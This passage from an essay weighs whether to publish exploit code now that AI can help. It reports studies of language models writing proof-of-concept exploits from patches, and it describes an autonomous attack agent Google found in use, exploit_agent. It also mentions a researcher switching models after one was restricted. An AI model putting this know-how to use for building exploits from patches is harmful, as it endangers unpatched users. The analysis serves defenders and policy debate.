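Vendors told Project Zero that shortening the deadline immediately would expose users to attacks on unfixed flaws. They also feared that companies would put Project Zero's reports ahead of more serious ones, or would stop trying to meet a deadline they knew they would miss. Silvanovich's answer is to shorten the deadline gradually so that vendors can improve. The Kenna study does not show whether this will work. It found that early exploits did not make organisations install patches sooner, but it did not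 measure how long vendors took to write the patches.

Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a shorter limit of seven days for flaws that attackers are already using. The team can delay publication to prevent very widespread harm, but it has granted only five exceptions in 12 years.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have gone further and now want reports of low- and medium-severity flaws to go straight to their public bug tracker, according to Bressers (2026) in *Dear Open Source Developers*. Bressers supports this because open-source projects are overwhelmed with reports, and handling some as ordinary bugs relieves some of the pressure. Silvanovich rejects using severity to decide when to publish details, arguing that it affects how much harm a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it.

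### Releasing a test without the exploit

Another compromise is to release a test that shows whether a system is vulnerable but does not take control of it. This would meet an administrator's most urgent need while giving attackers less help than a full exploit would. During the React2Shell episode, the security company Assetnote and others released scanners for unpatched sites. Davidson called these scanners "very effective".

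Davidson also explained that a scanner could flag a protected site, because some hosting companies had blocked the attack inside the running software. Davidson thought that many of the resulting reports to bug bounty programmes, which pay people for finding flaws, might be false alarms. At that point Davidson could not share any method for determining with certainty whether a site was vulnerable, and advised anyone in doubt to patch. This supports the publishers' reply that a full exploit is a better test, although a false alarm here led at worst to unnecessary work, whereas a fake PoC could leave a vulnerable site unpatched.

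Attackers can also use a scanner to find targets. Baines noticed that a public scanning script for React2Shell closely matched attack traffic that VulnCheck had recorded, including a label identifying Assetnote's scanner. The match does not show who copied whom. A harmless test also has limited use for detection engineers, because it may not leave the same traces as a real attack.

### Giving details only to vetted defenders

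Critics usually object that vetted access, such as Anyday Security's downloads for verified defenders, favours large firms and leaves small defenders out.

React2Shell provides some evidence against that objection. Before the announcement, Meta and Vercel worked with companies that provide hosting and web firewalls, which filter out malicious requests. Davidson says this protected vulnerable users "from the very moment the CVE was published". A small site that used one of these companies could benefit without its owner knowing about the flaw. But a small organisation that ran its own server without such a service still had to patch.

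*Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit* (Space Rogue, 2026) describes the same kind of arrangement at Semgrep, a security company. Semgrep learned of a serious flaw within a day of the planned announcement, added detections and protections to its product, and prepared notices for its customers. Another security company then published roughly six hours early, before the vendor had released a patch. Space Rogue, a security veteran, blames marketing and argues that embargoes depend on trust. The episode also shows the weakness of private sharing, since a single company can end the secrecy for everyone. Users of Semgrep's product got the head start, which supports the complaint about small defenders.

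Small defenders are at a disadvantage even when exploits are published openly. After the React2Shell vulnerability was disclosed, they depended on a security company, VulnCheck, to sort the working exploits from the broken ones and share the results for free. But open publication let one GitHub user turn the exploit into a tool that installs a filter against further attacks. A scheme that shared details only with vetted recipients could prevent such work unless it also admitted volunteers and small organisations.

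## How much a published exploit still gives attackers

The case for withholding exploit details depends on how much work a published exploit still saves attackers. If an AI model can rebuild the exploit from the patch in an hour, withholding it does very little to protect users.

### Rebuilding an exploit from public information

The Illinois experiment left this open because its agent could search the web for other people's exploits. In *A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how well models write exploits with each kind of public information. They rebuilt software containing 100 known web application flaws and asked two models for a proof-of-concept exploit for each flaw. The models worked from the text in the prompt, and the team added information to it in roughly the order it becomes public.

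| Information and help given | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 8% | 8% |
| Description and patch | 13% | 20% |
| Also the full source files that the patch changed | 21% | 34% |
| Description, patch and all relevant functions, selected by hand | 38% | 54% |
| Also step-by-step prompts, examples and feedback | 68% | 72% |

A flaw counted only if all three attempts produced a working PoC. Fang and colleagues required only one success in five attempts, which helps explain why their 87% is so far above the 8% here. The eight descriptions that were enough on their own were unusually informative. Three explained how to exploit the flaw, and the other five clearly named its cause, such as the vulnerable component and parameter.

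Most failures happened because a patch shows the mistake in the code, but often not how a visitor's request can reach that code from a public page. This information was missing in 81% of GPT-4o's failures and 86% of DeepSeek-R1's. A published exploit supplies it, so an exploit added a great deal to the patch for an attacker using these models.

The two highest figures depended on human experts, who selected the relevant code by hand, judged whether each attack had worked, and ran failed PoCs to collect feedback for the model. Some PoCs were also mild, since a database error message could count as success for one type of flaw.

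Both models are now old, and an AI agent can search the rest of the source code for itself, so the percentages are a poor guide to what attackers can do in late 2026. The order of the results is more likely to hold, because each addition leaves less for the model to work out.

Anyday Security ran a more recent test in November 2026 with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. Anyone can download the model and run it on their own hardware, where no company can refuse a request or close an account. Anyday gave it only the advisory and the patch for each flaw. The flaws were memory-corruption bugs in the Chrome and Firefox browsers and in the Windows and Linux kernels, the core of each operating system. Such bugs are usually much harder to exploit than the web flaws that Zhao and colleagues studied.

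The model produced at least a reproducible crash for more than 200 flaws. In 80% of the cases where it built a working exploit, there was no public exploit it could have copied. The median cost was $25.42 and the lowest was $6.36.

These figures do not give a success rate, because Anyday says only that it tried "hundreds" of flaws and does not separate the crashes from the working exploits. Anyday also has a commercial interest in the result, because its business is giving verified defenders access to such exploits.

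Writing an exploit for the one flaw described in detail, which is in the Linux kernel's networking code, cost $48.65. The main US vulnerability database rates this flaw as critical and open to attack over a network, but Anyday's exploit only raised the privileges of someone who already had access to the machine, which is less serious. Even so, the test is good evidence that a freely available model can now exploit a difficult flaw from the patch alone, though it doesn't show how often that happens.

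### What attackers have done with patches

Google's threat intelligence group said in September 2026 that it had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that two months later the group had found attackers using one. The tool, called exploit_agent, was on a server its operator had left exposed. It compares the code of popular web applications before and after each patch, looks for the flaw, writes an exploit and runs it, with no human involved.

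The same server held data stolen from victims, but some of it may have come from ordinary attacks, because the server also held password-guessing software. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that a comment in the configuration file called the tool a "pilot". The discovery shows that someone has automated the whole process, but not how often it works. Google also warned of a flood of AI-written exploits that do not work, despite claims that they do.

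Two flaws in PaperCut's print management servers give a better idea of how quickly exploits can appear. Attackers were already using the flaws in late August, before the company disclosed them. Within a day of disclosure, security researchers had used LLMs to build working exploits. Four days after disclosure, a new campaign hit hundreds of organisations, probably with exploits that its operators had also built with LLMs. If any of the researchers had published an exploit by then, those operators may have started from it.

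Madhavapeddy, whose website received suspicious requests about ten minutes after the cohttp fix became visible, collected similar cases. Nobody had published a PoC for a flaw in marimo, a tool for writing Python notebooks, but attackers first tried to exploit it nine hours after the advisory, so secrecy about the exploit delayed them by at most that long. For a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, the first attempt came 20 hours after the advisory.

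Madhavapeddy also cites an industry figure for the mean time from patch to first exploitation, which fell from about 63 days in 2018–19 to minus 7 days, meaning that attacks now begin on average a week before the patch. An exploit that a researcher publishes after the patch cannot have caused those early attacks. But a few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can greatly lower the average. It also covers only the first attacker, who is likely to be among the most skilled, whereas publication mainly helps the less skilled.

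### When several people find the same flaw

Attackers may not need the patch if their own models can find the flaw. Stanley (2026), an open-source developer, raised this in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, an April post to the public mailing list oss-security. Stanley asked whether there was still any point in embargoing flaws found by AI, and worried that companies train their models on users' prompts, so a model that one person has used to study a secret flaw might later help someone else find it.

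A simpler way for this to happen is for two people to ask similar models similar questions. Clemens Lang, who works on cryptography at Red Hat, reported that independent groups using LLMs were submitting reports of the same flaw while it was still under embargo. In a later message in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bachmeyer (2026) concluded that maintainers should treat any flaw found with a public LLM as already public. An embargo slows the fix, and nobody can know who else has found the flaw and kept quiet.

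One participant, writing from a company's sales address, disagreed, having reported about a dozen flaws to a large project without hearing that any was a duplicate. This person argued that public reports put maintainers under time pressure and help attackers. Bachmeyer replied that many projects no longer answer bad AI-generated reports, so the lack of a reply is weak evidence that the flaws were new. Lang gave no numbers either, and how often people report the same flaw is only indirect evidence of how often attackers find it too.

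Even if embargoes are failing, that alone doesn't mean researchers should publish exploits. Tarreau (2026), replying in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, had predicted the end of embargoes months earlier and now releases fixes as soon as possible. But Tarreau also removes unnecessary details from the public notes on each code change. A maintainer can give up on secrecy before the patch and, without contradiction, still try to make it harder for attackers to build an exploit from the patch.

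### PHP2Shell

Reports seem to conflict on whether attackers were exploiting PHP2Shell, the pair of PHP flaws that Luitjes analysed. Most of the conflict comes from the reports' different dates and from confusing attempts with successful break-ins.

The flaws leaked before a patch was available. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attempts to exploit them began on 17 October, four days before the patches. The security company OffSeq runs honeypots, decoy machines that record attacks, and its *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) dates the first suspicious request they received to the evening of 20 October, about 16 hours before the fix.

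PHP's developers released the patches on 21 October. Proof-of-concept exploits were appearing by then, Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, and mass activity followed soon afterwards. By the next day Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had yet worked, according to Constantin (2026) in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*.

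Confirmed break-ins came later. On 28 October, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers had hit targets in four countries and compromised 24 firewalls. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* also describes some successful attacks but no mass compromise.

The early headlines therefore used "exploitation" to mean attempted attacks, while the officials were talking about successful ones up to 22 October. The number of attempts is also a poor measure of the number of attackers. OffSeq's decoys recorded only nine source addresses in the first 48 hours, and one of them sent 269 requests. The decoys could not be broken into, so they could not show whether any attack would have worked.

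No patch was public on 17 October, so the attackers who made attempts that day must have relied on either the leak or an independent discovery. Once PoCs were public, far more people tried to exploit the flaws, but few are known to have succeeded. One likely reason is that the best exploit Luitjes found needed conditions that are rare on a busy website. Another is that administrators patched quickly. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes mass patching around the world.

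This partly supports both sides. Secrecy failed before the patch was ready, and the public code was less useful to attackers than people had feared. But the rise in attempts suggests that many people will run an exploit as soon as they can get one, and a more reliable PoC might have given them access.

### Whether defenders can rebuild exploits too

One objection to publishing is that if AI lets attackers cheaply rebuild an exploit from the patch, defenders can do the same, so they have less need for anyone to publish it. The PaperCut case fits this objection, since researchers had working exploits within a day without waiting for someone else's.

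The objection is weaker for defenders who lack money, skill or access to models. Even the smallest obstacle, the fee for running the model, can be too much for some of them. At Anyday's median price, rebuilding exploits for 1,000 flaws would cost about $25,000, which a bank could easily pay but a volunteer project could not. An attacker can spend far less, because one good exploit for one popular product may be enough, while a defender has to consider every serious flaw in the software they use.

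Testing PoCs takes more resources than generating them with AI. Zhao and colleagues spent about $40 on the two models, but more than 600 hours building systems to test the PoCs on, or about six hours per flaw. Checking the results took at least another 121 hours. Defenders need test systems like these because they cannot safely experiment on machines their organisation depends on, whereas attackers can try a draft exploit on other people's machines and move on if it fails.

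A failed exploit misleads defenders more than attackers, because a defender who tests with it may conclude that a vulnerable system is safe. This could have happened with the fake proof-of-concept exploits for React2Shell. The tester has to know enough about the flaw to tell whether the exploit failed because it was broken or because the machine was patched. The many non-working exploits make this harder, and they make an exploit that a trusted researcher has checked more valuable.

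Restrictions on AI models may also affect defenders more than attackers. Madhavapeddy had to switch from Claude Fable to DeepSeek V4 Pro to check the cohttp code. Attackers can switch models too, and exploit_agent was connected to several, including some that ran locally. Tarreau argues that a determined person can get the same results as with a larger model by running a small one repeatedly. Larger models are faster, but Tarreau thinks this matters only to defenders, who have to find the flaw before someone else uses it.

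A security company with its own laboratory can rebuild most of what it needs without a published exploit, though publication saves it some work. A volunteer who writes free detection rules may not be able to, so a rule may not get written unless the exploit is published. One defender could rebuild the exploit for everyone, but defenders would then face the original dispute over whether to publish it or give it only to vetted recipients.

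### An invented example

A simple calculation shows how these effects combine. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that a vendor releases a patch at hour zero and that a system is exposed from the moment attackers have an exploit until its defence is in place:

exposure = defence time − attack time

Without a published exploit, attackers need 24 hours to write one and defenders need 48 hours to produce a detection rule that blocks the attack, so defenders are exposed for 24 hours. If a researcher publishes an exploit at hour zero, attackers need 2 hours to put it to use and defenders need 6 to write the rule, so exposure falls to 4 hours.

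Publication would not speed up the defence of a small company that uses no detection rules and installs the patch after a week (168 hours). It would increase the company's exposure from 144 hours to 166.

The next two cases add AI. In one, AI cuts the time attackers need without a published exploit from 24 hours to 3. In the other, it also cuts the time defenders need without one from 48 hours to 8. The times after publication stay the same.

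| Case | Uses detection rules: exploit withheld | Uses detection rules: exploit published | Only patches: exploit withheld | Only patches: exploit published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 hours | 4 hours | 144 hours | 166 hours |
| AI helps attackers | 45 hours | 4 hours | 165 hours | 166 hours |
| AI helps attackers and defenders | 5 hours | 4 hours | 165 hours | 166 hours |

Publication reduces exposure whenever it saves defenders more time than it saves attackers. Without AI, it saves defenders 42 hours and attackers 22 hours. When AI helps only attackers, publication saves them one hour, so it does little harm to the company that only patches and helps users of detection rules a lot. When AI helps both sides, publication makes little difference to anyone. Defenders who cannot use AI themselves are still in the second case, where they gain most from a published exploit.

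The result depends heavily on the assumption that someone turns the exploit into a working rule within six hours. In Shoaib and colleagues' study, public rules that followed a PoC typically came about three weeks later. A company that patches after a week would already be patched by then, so publication would affect it the same way as the company that uses no rules.

The calculation also treats all attackers as one group with one attack time. Some people can't write an exploit even with AI, or won't bother to, so they don't threaten anyone through this flaw while the exploit stays secret. Once it is public, the company that only patches is exposed to them for 166 hours, even if publication saved skilled attackers little time. The harm from publishing therefore depends on how many such people remain, and tools like exploit_agent could reduce that number by doing the work for them.
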